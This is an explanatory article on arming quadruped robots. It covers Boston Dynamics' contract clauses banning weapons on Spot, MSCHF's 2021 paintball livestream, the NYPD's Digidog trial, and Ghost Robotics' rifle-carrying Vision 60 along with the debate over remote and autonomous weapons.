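# Armed robot dogs and Boston Dynamics' response: Spot's Rampage, Ghost Robotics' rifle and the 2022 pledge

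## Spot and the contract that forbids arming it

A quadruped robot, or robot dog, is a four-legged walking machine. A person usually steers it remotely, while the robot keeps its balance and steps around obstacles by itself. It can climb stairs and cross rubble that would stop wheels or tracks, and its back can carry a payload, such as a camera, a gas sensor or a mechanical arm. In 2021 and 2022, an art group, a manufacturer and some private owners attached guns to robot dogs. Boston Dynamics, the Waltham, Massachusetts, company whose robot Spot had made such machines famous, publicly objected. Its contract already barred customers from arming Spot, and in October 2022 it and five other companies pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots.

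Spot weighs about 75 pounds and is roughly the size of a German Shepherd, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). An operator can drive it from a tablet or record an inspection route that it repeats without help.

### From military research to a commercial robot

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as an offshoot of the Leg Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He had earlier studied videos of kangaroos and ostriches at Carnegie Mellon University, when few engineers worked on machines that run and jump. The American military paid for much of the work that followed. In *Maker of fearsome animal robots slowly emerges from stealth*, O'Brien (2018) cited a federal contracting database that lists more than $150 million in defence funding for the company since 1994. Former employees told him that the firm had worked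 more like a well-funded research lab than a business.

The best-known product of that period was BigDog, a mechanical pack mule meant to carry soldiers' gear over ground too rough for vehicles. The company reportedly began it in 2003 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A larger successor was as loud as a lawnmower, and DARPA had dropped it by the end of 2015. Spot came out of the same work. The first version, which was smaller, quieter and battery-powered, appeared in February 2015. Later that year, US Marines tried it as a scout ahead of a rifle squad in a room-clearing exercise.

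By then the company had changed hands. Google bought it in December 2013 and did not want defence work, so the military contracts began to wind down. Google grew impatient because the company had no product to sell, and in 2017 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to buy it. The South Korean carmaker Hyundai took over in June 2021 and holds 80 percent. SoftBank kept the rest.

In 2018 Raibert told O'Brien that he did not rule out military applications, and he compared robots with cars, computers and lasers, which also have more than one use. "If there's a scary part, it's just that people are scary," he said. The company did not answer when O'Brien asked whether it had ever entertained proposals to weaponize its machines. At a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2019, Raibert predicted that Boston Dynamics would "probably" have military customers, but said it would prohibit them,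 like everyone else, from using Spot to harm people (Boston.com, *The CEO of Boston Dynamics says it ‘really bothers’ him*, 2019). A few weeks later he told AFP, "We don't want anybody to weaponise them," and said that Spot's licence agreement already ruled out harming or intimidating a person.

At that point Boston Dynamics did not sell Spot but leased more than 150 of the robots to selected customers. Michael Perry, its vice president for business development, said in WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog* (2019) that the company preferred leases because it wanted to choose its customers and be able to take a robot back if one of them broke the agreement. The Massachusetts State Police bomb squad had just returned a Spot after three months. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts wanted state law to govern such machines,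 saying that "a terms of service agreement is just insufficient."

Online sales of Spot opened on 16 June 2020, at $74,500 a robot. At first only businesses in the United States could buy, and the web shop limited each buyer to two, as VentureBeat reported. Boston Dynamics (2020) announced that every order would fall under terms of sale that "require the beneficial use of its robots". Selling the robots was convenient for both sides, but the company lost the control that Perry had described seven months before, because a seller cannot simply take back a machine that somebody else owns.

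### What the buyer agrees to

At the launch, the company summarized its ban by saying that Spot "must not be used as a weapon or configured to hold a weapon", as quoted in Fox News' *Boston Dynamics’ Spot robot dog is now for sale* (2020). Customers also could not use it to harm or intimidate people or animals, or to break the law. The company cited the rule against harm and intimidation again in a February 2021 statement that Vice reported.

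The contract has changed since then. The clause numbers and wording below come from version 1.24 of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), dated 11 December 2025. The 2020 summary shows that a ban on arming Spot existed from the first day of sales, but some of today's clauses may have been added later.

Clause 5.2.2 sets out the ban in a list of "Prohibited Uses". A buyer may not intentionally use the robot to harm or intimidate any person or animal, may not use it as a weapon, and may not use it "to enable any weapon". A customer who sends an unarmed Spot to frighten a neighbour has therefore broken the rule. The words about enabling cover a robot that only carries the thing that does the damage. They seem wider than the 2020 phrase about holding a weapon, though the company still uses the older phrase when it describes its terms to the public. The contract doesn't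 define "weapon", which hardly matters for a rifle but might for a paintball gun.

The direct penalty for a prohibited use, under clause 5.2, is the loss of the warranty. This penalty is mild because the warranty lasts only twelve months, unless the customer pays for a longer service plan, and someone willing to mount a gun on a $75,000 robot is probably not concerned about losing free repairs.

In clause 8.2, the buyer also promises not to put the robot to any prohibited use, and accepts the risk of doing so. Under clause 5.2 the buyer would only lose the warranty, but breaking this promise is a breach of contract, for which Boston Dynamics can sue. A judge in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, would hear the case without a jury.

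In clause 8.4 the buyer also agrees to follow the company's ethical principles, which are published on its website. In these principles, Boston Dynamics undertakes not to authorize or work with anyone who wants to use its robots "as weapons or autonomous targeting systems". The ban therefore also covers an unarmed Spot that picks out targets for a weapon elsewhere. But most of the principles describe the company's own conduct ("We build trustworthy robots"), and it is not obvious what a customer would have to do to breach them. The clause also leaves open whether the buyer is bound by the principles as they stood on the day of the sale or by later versions.

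Clause 8.5 also requires American police forces and other public safety agencies to adopt and publish a policy on the robot's use before their first one arrives. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization, but the clause leaves its content largely to the agency, although the ban in clause 5.2.2 applies to agencies as to any other buyer. Agency staff must also take a basic training course. In 2019 the ACLU had asked the Massachusetts State Police for a policy of this kind and received none. Agencies can also publish policies for other reasons. The New York Police Department wrote *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), which covers the Spot it calls "Digidog", to comply with an amended city law.

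If a customer arms a Spot and the robot injures a bystander who then sues Boston Dynamics, clause 9.2 requires the customer to take over the defence and pay the damages, except to the extent that the company's own negligence or misconduct caused the injury. Clause 10.3 normally bars both parties from recovering indirect losses from each other, and it caps the company's total liability to the customer at roughly what the customer has paid. Neither limit applies when someone breaches clause 8.2. Because the cap protects only the company, the practical change for a buyer who arms the robot is that Boston Dynamics could try to claim indirect losses, such as orders it lost after a video of an armed Spot spread worldwide, though it would still have to prove the loss and collect the money.

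### The licence, the lease and the second owner

All of these remedies are slow or easy for the buyer to ignore, unlike the loss of the software licence. Under clause 4.2 the buyer owns the hardware on delivery, but Boston Dynamics still owns the software, which the buyer may run only for the period stated in the order. Clause 11.1 ends that permission "automatically and immediately" if the buyer intentionally uses the robot to harm or intimidate, as a weapon, or to enable one. The company then "may disable some or all Product functionality" without a court order and, as the clause is worded, without first warning the customer.

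"Software" here includes the robot's operating software, controller applications and programming interfaces, so a buyer who loses the licence keeps the 75-pound robot but cannot lawfully make it walk. Clause 8.1 rules out the obvious workaround by forbidding the buyer to decompile or reverse engineer anything.

The licence was also part of the company's thinking in 2020, but Perry described it in two ways. In an Associated Press interview, published by the Daily Herald as *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*, he said the company would void the warranty, refuse repairs and decline to renew the licence, so the robot would work until the licence expired and eventually deactivate. He told The Verge, in remarks that Smithsonian Magazine repeated, that harmful use would invalidate the licence and the customer "wouldn't be able to use the robot", which is closer to the present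 clause. Boston Dynamics' current *FAQ* is milder than either account. It lists the loss of the warranty, updates, service, repair and replacement, but omits the company's right to disable the robot.

A right to disable a robot is useful only if the company knows what has happened and can reach the robot. The terms of sale do not require buyers to report a new payload or keep the robot connected to the internet. In 2021, a Spot owned by the art group MSCHF led to a dispute over whether and how the company would use such a power.

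Boston Dynamics is in a much stronger position when it leases a Spot than when it sells one. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the robot remains the company's "sole and exclusive property". The customer must not arm it and must ensure that nobody else does, a duty missing from the terms of sale, which hold the buyer responsible for its own use. Boston Dynamics may inspect the robot on ten days' notice. Credible information that a customer intends to violate a material term counts as default, so the company can act before a weapon appears. After a default, it may cancel the lease, demand the remaining rent and repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process". The terms are inconsistent about notice, since the list of remedies begins with ten days' written notice but the line on repossession requires none.

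Boston Dynamics' ban on arming Spot is hardest to enforce against someone who buys the robot used. Nothing in the terms of sale prevents an ordinary commercial buyer from reselling the hardware, and no clause requires the seller to pass on the ban. The company plainly expects resale, since clause 2.2 sets conditions for universities that bought at a discount and want to sell to someone outside academia. The contract binds the two parties and their "permitted successors and assigns", which it does not define. A stranger who buys a Spot at a bankruptcy auction has agreed to nothing, so the promise in clause 8.2 and the indemnity in clause 9.2 are of doubtful use against that person. The company also has little recourse against the first buyer, who promised to answer only for its own use. An exception is clause 15.9, which requires a buyer who resells the robot for "ultra-hazardous" purposes,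 those in which one can reasonably expect severe injury or death, to compensate the company for resulting claims. A sale to someone who openly plans to mount a gun would seem to qualify.

After a resale, the ban again depends mostly on the software licence. The licence is non-transferable, so the second owner gets a robot without permission to run it. If that owner asks Boston Dynamics for a licence, the company can make the weapons ban a condition. If the owner runs the robot without one, the company's complaint would rest on copyright rather than on a broken promise about weapons. The company would also first have to find out that the robot had been sold.

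### Screening before the sale

Refusing a sale would be easier than pursuing a customer afterwards, so screening matters. Boston Dynamics compares every purchase request with the US government's lists of denied persons and entities. When it opened sales in Europe and Canada, it excluded countries under American export restrictions, according to its *Spot now available for purchase in the European Union*. These checks catch people the government has already identified, but not a buyer with a clean record and an unusual plan for the robot. Perry told The Verge in 2020 that "there's not a lot that we can do ahead of time" beyond confirming that the purchase was valid and the buyer was not on a watch list. A writer for The Robot Report expected the condition of beneficial use to be very hard to enforce.

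Talking with customers does somewhat more to prevent misuse. During the leasing period, Perry's staff discussed the intended use with each customer at the outset, and Boston Dynamics wrote in 2022 that it still works with prospective customers to understand their plans and explain its policies. The only refusal Perry described in the AP interview didn't involve a weapon. Someone wanted Spot for a haunted house, and the company declined. "It frames the robot in a negative context," he said. The ban on intimidation could cover this case, since haunted houses are meant to frighten people, but Perry's explanation was about public trust in robots. This screening depends on customers disclosing their plans, as this one did.

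### Selling to soldiers and arming the robot

The rules restrict how customers use Spot, but armies and police forces may buy it. The company says on its FAQ page that the military uses its robots, "but only in non-weaponized applications", such as remote inspection of hazardous places, rescue and logistics. In its ethical principles, it describes work for governments that keep people safe as part of its mission, provided that they observe the ban on weapons and targeting. Soldiers took Spot on a training exercise in France in 2021. Police are larger customers, at least in North America, where more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed confrontations) now use the robot, according to figures the company gave Bloomberg. They send it into armed standoffs, hostage rescues and chemical accidents.

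The contract forbids arming Spot, and that rule applies equally to military and civilian buyers. It does not forbid military or police use altogether, as many critics would prefer. The company's 2019 statement in The Robot Report that Spot was not intended for military missions described the product and did not bar military buyers.

The distinction is harder to keep in practice. In 2016 the Dallas police put explosives on a bomb disposal robot and used it to kill a sniper who had shot five officers dead. The robot was not a Spot, but police buy such machines for purposes Boston Dynamics approves of, and they turned this one into a weapon during a single emergency. Even a Spot that carries only a camera may well help an armed team shoot better if it enters a building ahead of them and shows them where a man is standing. Boston Dynamics evidently regards such scouting as a way of keeping people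 out of danger and sells the robot for it. A lawyer could still ask whether the robot had helped "to enable any weapon", and the terms of sale contain no definition that would settle the question.

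## Spot's Rampage, the paintball project of February 2021

In February 2021, the Brooklyn art collective MSCHF (pronounced "mischief") mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let strangers fire it over the internet, raising the question of what counts as a weapon. MSCHF, which operates as a company, bought the robot for $74,500 and called the project Spot's Rampage. At the time, it released a new product or stunt every two weeks. Earlier ones included sneakers filled with holy water and a dog collar that turned barks into swear words. According to Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, nobody had put pictures of a Spot with a gun online before.

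MSCHF set up a mock art gallery at its headquarters, with white walls, stacked boxes and imitation artworks, including a Venus de Milo. The livestream began at 1 p.m. New York time on Wednesday, 24 February. Every two minutes the website picked a visitor at random, who drove the robot from a phone and fired at whatever the onboard camera showed. Boing Boing (2021) pointed out a precedent for remote shooting as art from 1995, when the performance group Survival Research Laboratories let people in a Japanese office building operate a lethal projectile launcher in San Francisco over the web. MSCHF used a machine that American businesses could order online.

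A few reporters drove the robot before the public did. The Daily Dot's reporter tried hard to ram a stack of boxes, but Spot's obstacle detection kept it from hitting them head-on. The robot fell over twice on a slick patch of floor, rolled over and stood up again. Boston Dynamics' built-in safeguards did not interfere with the paintball gun on the robot's back.

Boston Dynamics first revealed the project in a statement on Twitter on Friday, 19 February, which said an unnamed "art group" was planning "a spectacle". Some reports date the statement to 20 February because it was already the 20th in Asia. MSCHF announced Spot's Rampage the following Monday. Vice remarked that Boston Dynamics had helped the campaign by condemning it before anyone knew what it was.

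### The argument about the dancing videos

MSCHF objected to Boston Dynamics' advertising. The company's videos of dancing robots had drawn millions of views, and Matt Rayfield, MSCHF's programmer, told Digital Trends that they were shifting the "Overton window", the range of what the public finds acceptable. He said someone who later met such a robot on patrol would think first of a "cute dancing dog" and feel less threatened. Daniel Greenberg, the group's head of strategy, said the YouTubers who got early access to Spot had all done "cute, normalizing things" with it, although the company had started with money from DARPA and the Navy. He also asked who, apart from MSCHF, would spend $75,000 on a Spot.

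According to BBC's *Spot*, Boston Dynamics had sold 400 Spots in the previous year, and its customers worked in construction, mining and nuclear power and on oil rigs. Police forces were also customers, but Greenberg was wrong to hint that only sinister buyers could afford the robot.

The manifesto on the project's website went further than the interviews. Inquirer's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage* (2021) quoted its warning about an oppressor who can pull a trigger without being there. The project demonstrated that this was possible when a Digital Trends reporter thousands of miles away was firing paintballs in Brooklyn within thirty seconds of receiving a link.

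MSCHF also wrote that everyone who takes one look at Spot knows that it will "definitely be used by police and the military to murder people". This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about the videos, because if everyone already knows, the dancing has fooled nobody. Perhaps the group meant that people can recognize a danger and still get used to it, which is closer to what Rayfield said about the Overton window.

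In its statement, Boston Dynamics condemned the portrayal of its technology "in any way that promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". It said that provocative art can be useful, but that this work "fundamentally misrepresents Spot and how it is being used". Michael Perry, the vice president who had explained the sales terms in 2020, told Digital Trends that MSCHF was repeating the usual story that robots are sentient and out to hurt people, and that Boston Dynamics made lighthearted videos to correct it. He argued that people whose first thought is of Spot attacking will miss what it can do in an unstable mine or a radioactive building.

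Perry had a commercial reason to care about this, because a company that wants its machines to walk around workplaces loses business if the workers are afraid of them. "The key goal for us is to make sure people trust robots," he had told the Associated Press when sales opened, in an interview that NDTV carried.

Perry's reply missed part of MSCHF's point. A person controlled the robot at every moment of Spot's Rampage, so the project didn't depend on a sentient robot. MSCHF feared who would control such robots later. Perry was describing how customers used Spot in 2021, while MSCHF was predicting how people would use it in the future, so both could be right. Defector's *Boston Dynamics* raised the harder question of why the company had supplied a Spot to the New York police if it worried so much about intimidation. The company answered that police send the robot into danger in place of officers.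 That use complies with the contract, but the answer wouldn't satisfy someone who finds the police themselves intimidating.

### The offer of two more robots

Boston Dynamics tried to persuade MSCHF not to use the gun, but the two sides give different accounts of how. MSCHF said on its website that the company had promised "another TWO Spots for FREE if we took the gun off". The group's gallery, Perrotin, later called this an attempted bribe.

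Perry told Digital Trends that MSCHF had first approached the company several months earlier about doing something with Spot, and that he had suggested sending a couple of the robots to a gallery to paint live with the new mechanical arm. "They said, 'oh, that's interesting,'" he said. "And then they disappeared." When the group came back, it had the paintball plan. A company representative gave Daily Dot a different order of events, saying Boston Dynamics proposed the paintbrush as an alternative after it learned of the gun.

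The two accounts could describe the same pair of robots. If the painting idea was still open when MSCHF revealed its plan, Boston Dynamics was in effect offering two Spots in exchange for dropping the gun. The word "bribe" fits better if the company meant to give the robots away than to lend them for an exhibition, and Perry's account doesn't specify which. Two Spots would have cost $149,000 in the online shop, so a gift would have been an expensive way to prevent one afternoon of bad publicity.

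Perry said that Boston Dynamics often turns down a sale when the customer's plan breaks its rules. But MSCHF says that it disclosed the gun only after the robot had arrived, when it was too late for screening to stop the sale.

### Whether a paintball gun breaks the rules

Boston Dynamics said in a statement that customers must obey the law and may not use its robots to harm or intimidate people or animals, and that violations void the warranty. But Perry told Digital Trends that it was "unclear" whether the project violated the terms, and that the company was evaluating its legal options.

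MSCHF had the better case on harm. Spot fired at statues and walls in a closed room, and the public took part by phone. The rule protects people and animals, so it does not cover damage to MSCHF's own imitation artworks.

It is less clear whether the project used Spot to intimidate. Greenberg said that it was "incredibly frightening" to see the armed robot walk towards you, and the website called Spot an "empathy missile" aimed at the fight-or-flight instinct. MSCHF evidently wanted people to feel uneasy. But the haunted house that Perry had turned away would have frightened its visitors in person, whereas most of MSCHF's audience sat at home, and some of them controlled the robot. If a general unease about the future of policing counted as intimidation, a critical documentary that made Spot look menacing would break the contract too.

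The ban on weapons was the strongest ground for a complaint, but Boston Dynamics did not mention it in the passage about its terms. The Malaysian newspaper The Star (2020) reported in a photo caption that online buyers "must agree not to arm them", and the company had ruled out configuring Spot to hold a weapon in its launch summary. Under that wording, a customer breaks the rule by mounting a weapon, even if nobody is in the room and it never fires.

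The question then is whether a paintball gun is a weapon. Shops sell it as sports equipment, and players shoot one another with it for fun, although a paintball can blind an unprotected eye. But MSCHF called the robot a "war dog" and didn't present the project as sport. The project relied on viewers seeing the gun as a stand-in for a real one. Perry spoke of "putting a gun on the robot" and said it fell outside what the company wanted. Still, Boston Dynamics had not defined "weapon", and courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. The company's lawyers may well have preferred to avoid a court ruling for that reason.

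Boston Dynamics could also have objected to how the robot was treated. Clause 5.2.1 of its current terms, which may differ from those of February 2021, prohibits intentional damage, abuse and misuse. An owner who lets hundreds of strangers drive a Spot until it breaks has probably lost the warranty, regardless of what its gun fires. But such misuse is not among the events that automatically end the software licence and allow the company to disable the robot. To do that, the company would have to rely on something like the rule against weapons.

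### Could the company switch Spot off?

MSCHF expected that Boston Dynamics might disable the robot. It told visitors to its website that if the robot stopped working, they should know that the company had "a backdoor override built into each and every one of these little robots". Rayfield based this on Spot's documentation, which seemed to him to imply that Boston Dynamics could shut the robot down if it disliked what the owner was doing. He found this strange because the group had bought the robot, not leased it.

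Perry told Digital Trends that Boston Dynamics could not "reach into the back-end of the robot" and "flip a switch" to disable it instantly. If the company learned that a customer was using a robot illegally or harmfully, it could revoke the licence tied to the robot's serial number. The robot could then no longer connect to the company's server for its periodic software updates and, he said, "won't be active anymore".

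The two consequences differ, because a Spot that only missed its updates would keep walking on old software. They fit together if the robot must renew its licence periodically and stops when it can't, which agrees with what Perry had told the Associated Press in 2020. Such a sanction would matter to somebody who wanted to keep an armed robot for years, but it was nearly useless against a livestream due to last a few hours.

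Even a working kill switch would have been awkward for Boston Dynamics to use. Rayfield said that a shutdown would bring "a whole second wave of press" and would be great for the project, because people would ask what the company didn't want them to see. A shutdown would also have proved MSCHF right about the override in front of a live audience. Perry seemed resigned. "They're creative guys, they're going to do what they do with the robot," he said.

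### How the robot stopped

The show went ahead, and Spot did badly. Jackson (2021), in *A Step Backward For Ogres Everywhere*, wrote that the robot stumbled more and more as the shooting went on and ended up curled in a corner. Rayfield, in *Spot's Rampage* on his own website, wrote that it "didn't make it very long". Neither blamed Boston Dynamics. The robot had already slipped on the same floor during the Daily Dot reporter's trial, before the public took over, which suggests that poor footing was the cause.

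MSCHF's first gallery exhibition, which ran in New York from 3 November to 23 December 2022, came with a different explanation. According to Perrotin's *No More Tears, I'm Lovin' It* (2022), Boston Dynamics "remotely disabled" the group's Spot "via an undisclosed backdoor". MSCHF then covered the disabled robot with as many guns as would fit and showed it as a sculpture, *Spot's Revenge*.

There is reason for caution about this claim, because the gallery represented the artists and gave neither a date nor any technical evidence. The backdoor can hardly have been "undisclosed", since MSCHF had announced it on its website before the show and Rayfield had inferred it from Boston Dynamics' own documents. The same gallery text dates the start of Boston Dynamics' partnership with the New York police to the day after Spot's Rampage, but the police had already been using Spot for months. It also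 says that the public gradually destroyed the robot during the livestream, which would have left less for Boston Dynamics to disable. *MSCHF Takes Over Perrotin NYC* (2022), Hypebeast's review of the exhibition, attributes the robot's destruction to the public's shooting alone.

The claim may still have some basis. Perry had said before the event that the company would revoke the licence of a robot used harmfully, and a licence that lapsed weeks later would look to the robot's owner much like a remote shutdown. The robot could have faltered on the day from falls and rough handling, then lost its licence afterwards. Boston Dynamics has not publicly confirmed that it revoked a licence, and the question can't be settled without its records or MSCHF's.

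### What became of MSCHF's prediction

MSCHF claimed that cheerful videos were making the public less wary, and that police and soldiers would use Spot to kill. Both claims can be checked against later events and research.

Moses and Ford, who study the debate over autonomous weapons, examined 88,970 English-language tweets about Spot and its predecessors and summarized the results in The Conversation. They used a program that scores each tweet as positive, neutral or negative by its words. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of 117 months, and sentiment varied with recent videos and news about the robots. In February 2018, when Boston Dynamics released a video of one Spot opening a door for another, 35.5 percent of tweets were negative and 28 percent positive. In April 2020, when the news covered Spot helping hospitals triage COVID-19 patients, 55.8 percent were positive.

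So friendly pictures did go with friendlier tweets, as MSCHF supposed. But the program could not recognize sarcasm and counted "Great, just great" as praise, so the tweets were more negative than the scores indicated. Many users joked that humanity was doomed or compared Spot with the machines in *The Terminator* and in "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which robot dogs hunt people. The videos had apparently not put these people at ease. The tweets end in August 2020, six months before Spot's Rampage, so they cannot show whether the project changed anyone's mind. People who tweet about robots are also a poor sample of the public.

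Moses and Ford worried more about rescue than dancing. They argued that developers and military advocates use the promise of "saving lives" to make such robots acceptable, and that it works equally well for civilian and military customers. Perry's examples of the mine and the radioactive building are real uses, which Moses and Ford did not dispute, but an army can give the same reason for sending a robot into a house ahead of its soldiers.

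The French army tried Spot in combat exercises within about a month of the livestream. MSCHF was right that soldiers would want the robot, but the exercises provided no evidence for the claim that they would use it to kill.

The New York police had already acquired a Spot in December 2020, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science policy programme, and named it Digidog. On 23 February 2021, the day before MSCHF's show, officers sent it to scout the scene of a home invasion in the Bronx, and a passer-by's video of it spread on Twitter. Officers used the robot only a few times in all, including at a public housing building in Manhattan. Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021) reported that some people disliked the cost, others feared for civil liberties, and many found the robot creepy.

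The department had planned to keep testing the robot until August. On 22 April it cancelled the lease, worth roughly $94,000, and disclosed this when City Council leaders Ben Kallos and Corey Johnson subpoenaed its records. According to the public radio station KUNR (2021), deputy commissioner John Miller still defended the robot as a cheaper and more advanced way to keep officers out of danger. He said it had become a "target" in arguments about race and surveillance.

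Digidog carried no weapon, and perfect enforcement of Boston Dynamics' contract would not have prevented the trial or much changed the protesters' complaint. Kallos had proposed a bill to ban armed police robots, but it would not have stopped the department from using Spot either, as Connecticut Public (2021) noted. Public anger ended the trial, but the New York police brought Digidog back two years later, in April 2023.

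## Ghost Robotics' robot with a rifle, October 2021

Eight months after Spot's Rampage, Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia competitor of Boston Dynamics, exhibited a robot dog with a real rifle on its back. It showed the robot at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army, a trade show held in Washington on 11–13 October 2021. This time the manufacturer itself advertised the weapon. Panorama.am's *Robot dog armed with sniper rifle unveiled in US* (2021) reproduced a tweet in which Ghost presented a "sniper payload" for American and allied special forces.

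### A robot dog for the armed forces

Avik De and Gavin Kenneally started Ghost Robotics in 2015 while finishing doctorates at the University of Pennsylvania under Daniel Koditschek, a specialist in legged robots. Kenneally (2023) testified to Congress that they had simplified the hardware by using the leg motors to sense the ground. The robot detects a slip or a shove through its legs and corrects for it. Jiren Parikh, who joined the founders as chief executive, said the robot could climb stairs "completely blind", with its other sensors off.

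Parikh steered the company towards the military. In Digital Trends' *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots*, he recalled telling the founders that he did not want to be involved with "another Boston Dynamics robot", because Ghost would lose to Boston Dynamics. The armed forces needed robots, had the money to buy them, and had already paid for much of the founders' doctoral research. Ghost's first contract came from the Naval Special Warfare Command, according to 34th Street Magazine's *In the GRASP of Death* (2026).

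The military first used the company's main product, the Vision 60, for guard duty. A security squadron at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida used unarmed Vision 60s to patrol the perimeter. In the same 2020 interview with Digital Trends, Parikh said, "We've not heard once where [governments] want to use this for weapons."

The gun that appeared a year later doesn't necessarily contradict him. According to All Global News' *Robot Snipers* (2021), a summary of an interview with Parikh, the Nevada firearms company SWORD saw a market for the weapon and developed it on its own initiative. Parikh called Ghost's robots "walking tripods" and left the payloads to other companies.

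Ghost later told TechCrunch that it was "not going to dictate to our government customers how they use the robots", in remarks repeated in Seitz's *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog*. But it did restrict who could buy them. It said it sold only to the United States and allied governments and turned away enquiries from Russia and China. It also refused requests for entertainment and sensational demonstrations, so MSCHF would probably not have got a Vision 60. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, will sell to almost any lawful buyer but forbids weapons.

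Ghost's part was larger than the division of labour between robot and payload suggests. Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* reported that the company's own display at the show listed "lethality" among the robot's military uses.

### What stood on the show floor

SWORD's Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle, or SPUR, was a gun in a closed pod, with its own sights, on the back of a Vision 60. According to The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*, it appeared to be the first real weapon on one of Ghost's robots, though Ghost had earlier shown a robot with a shotgun-like device for disabling bombs.

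In a statement after the show, SWORD Defense (2021) said the rifle fires 6.5 Creedmoor, a cartridge first used in long-range target shooting and later adopted by American special forces. The company advertised "precision engagement at up to 1200 meters" and sights for day and night. TechEBlog's *Ghost Robotics Sword International Sniper Rifle Robot* also listed a thermal camera, 30-times zoom and a weight of 17 pounds. That must be the weight of the gun pod, because the current Vision 60 weighs 105 pounds.

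These are all advertised figures, and SWORD published no test results with them. The range needs the most caution. A good rifle in this calibre may be accurate at 1,200 metres, but that doesn't establish that an operator can hit a target at that distance with one mounted on a robot. Popular Science attributed the range claim to Ghost, but Ghost told The War Zone that it had not supplied the product card that gave the figure, so the claim is SWORD's.

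### Who decides to fire

Walking, aiming and choosing a target are separate tasks, and a machine can do one while a person does the others. The Vision 60 walks with a good deal of autonomy. The patrol robots at Tyndall could follow a set route, step around obstacles and alert a human to a possible intruder, none of which involves a decision to shoot. With a remotely operated gun, a person looks through the camera, picks the target and fires. An autonomous weapon, as the term is usually understood, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

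The makers said that the robot could walk autonomously and that its gun was fired remotely, but they denied that it chose targets autonomously. "There is a human controlling the weapon, there is no autonomy or AI," Parikh said in *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021). SWORD wrote that a trained service member had to operate the gun over an encrypted link, and that hardware and software safety mechanisms restricted it unless an operator was directly involved. On 19 October Ghost told Popular Science that the robot used its limited autonomy only to avoid obstacles and follow waypoints.

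Some coverage blurred this distinction. An article in The Conversation called the robot "the latest step towards autonomous weaponry", although the rifle needed a person to fire it. The word "unmanned" in SPUR's name means only that nobody sits in or stands behind the weapon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, told Futurism that ordinary people understand that "allowing machines to decide to kill humans is a bad idea". He may well be right, but according to SPUR's makers, the weapon left that decision to a person.

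The makers described only the version they exhibited. The War Zone pointed out that shops already sold gun sights that could detect and lock on to a target, with a person still approving the shot. An army could add one to a robot dog. The operator would then be approving a target the sight had detected, which is less control than finding and judging the target personally.

### Soldiers' lives and the critics' fears

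SWORD's main argument was that the robot could handle "first entry", the moment when troops enter a building, which it called the riskiest task for American service members. Kenneally, who became chief executive after Parikh died in March 2022, still makes the same case. He told Roaten in *Ghost Robotics unveils new robotic arm for UGV* that whoever enters a room first runs by far the greatest risk, and that he would rather "let the robot get shot at".

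But Kenneally was promoting a mechanical arm that opens doors, and his reasoning works just as well for an unarmed robot that shows soldiers what is in the room, so arming the robot requires a further argument. Parikh argued that a robot dog can climb stairs or cross rough ground to a good firing position while its operator stays hidden. Kelsey Atherton added in Popular Science that it could set up an ambush or draw enemy fire while soldiers moved. These are real military advantages, but they can be used to attack as well as to protect.

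Critics of remote weapons worry that they make force easier to use, because a commander who risks only a machine has one less reason to wait or negotiate. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Futurism he was not sure the robot dog raised "any new ethical questions" beyond those of other remotely piloted systems, since several countries already had armed drones and ground robots. That is a good answer to people who object only to this machine, but a weaker one to people who also object to armed drones. A robot that climbs stairs also takes remote shooting indoors, where the danger to soldiers has been some restraint on attacking. But an operator in no danger can wait to fire until it is clear who is in the room.

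Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told Futurism that "such weapons will be used by terrorists and rogue states." Keeping a human in control of the trigger doesn't address this risk, because the human might be a terrorist. Ghost can reduce the risk by choosing its customers, but only for its own robots, and other companies sell robot dogs far more cheaply.

Jeremy Elrod, SWORD's president, said in *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023) that the armed robot was for sale only to military clients and was "many, many years" from police use, if it ever got there. Critics expected armed robots to reach the police and pointed to the Pentagon's surplus programme, which since 1990 has passed on equipment originally worth nearly $8 billion to state and local forces. The agency in charge said it strips all weapons from robots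 before handing them over, but police could rearm them. The Dallas police improvised an armed robot in 2016.

In late 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have let police kill with robots as a last resort, then sent it back to committee after a week of protest. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that armed police robots marked "a new level of possible violence". So far the Vision 60 has reached the police without the rifle. In August 2025 Pennsylvania State Police drove one repeatedly into the back door of a house in Wilkes-Barre, where an armed suspect was holding out, and the distraction helped officers get in safely, Kenneally said in Steinberg (2026), in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*

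The fear that armed robots will drift towards autonomy has a practical basis, because a remotely operated gun is useless without its radio link. Atherton noted that an enemy could jam the link or feed the robot false information. An army that expects jamming therefore has a reason to let the robot operate without a human. Walsh thought that armies were already blurring the line between remote control and autonomy, and cited the killing of an Iranian scientist with an AI-assisted machine gun in November 2020.

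Ghost Robotics' *Robots in the Real World* argues that elected governments, rather than individual companies, should set the rules on weapons. It cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which regulates weapons with some autonomy but does not ban them all. This position is respectable on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a government but not the board of a robotics company. It also leaves Ghost with no stricter rule of its own if Washington loosens its rules.

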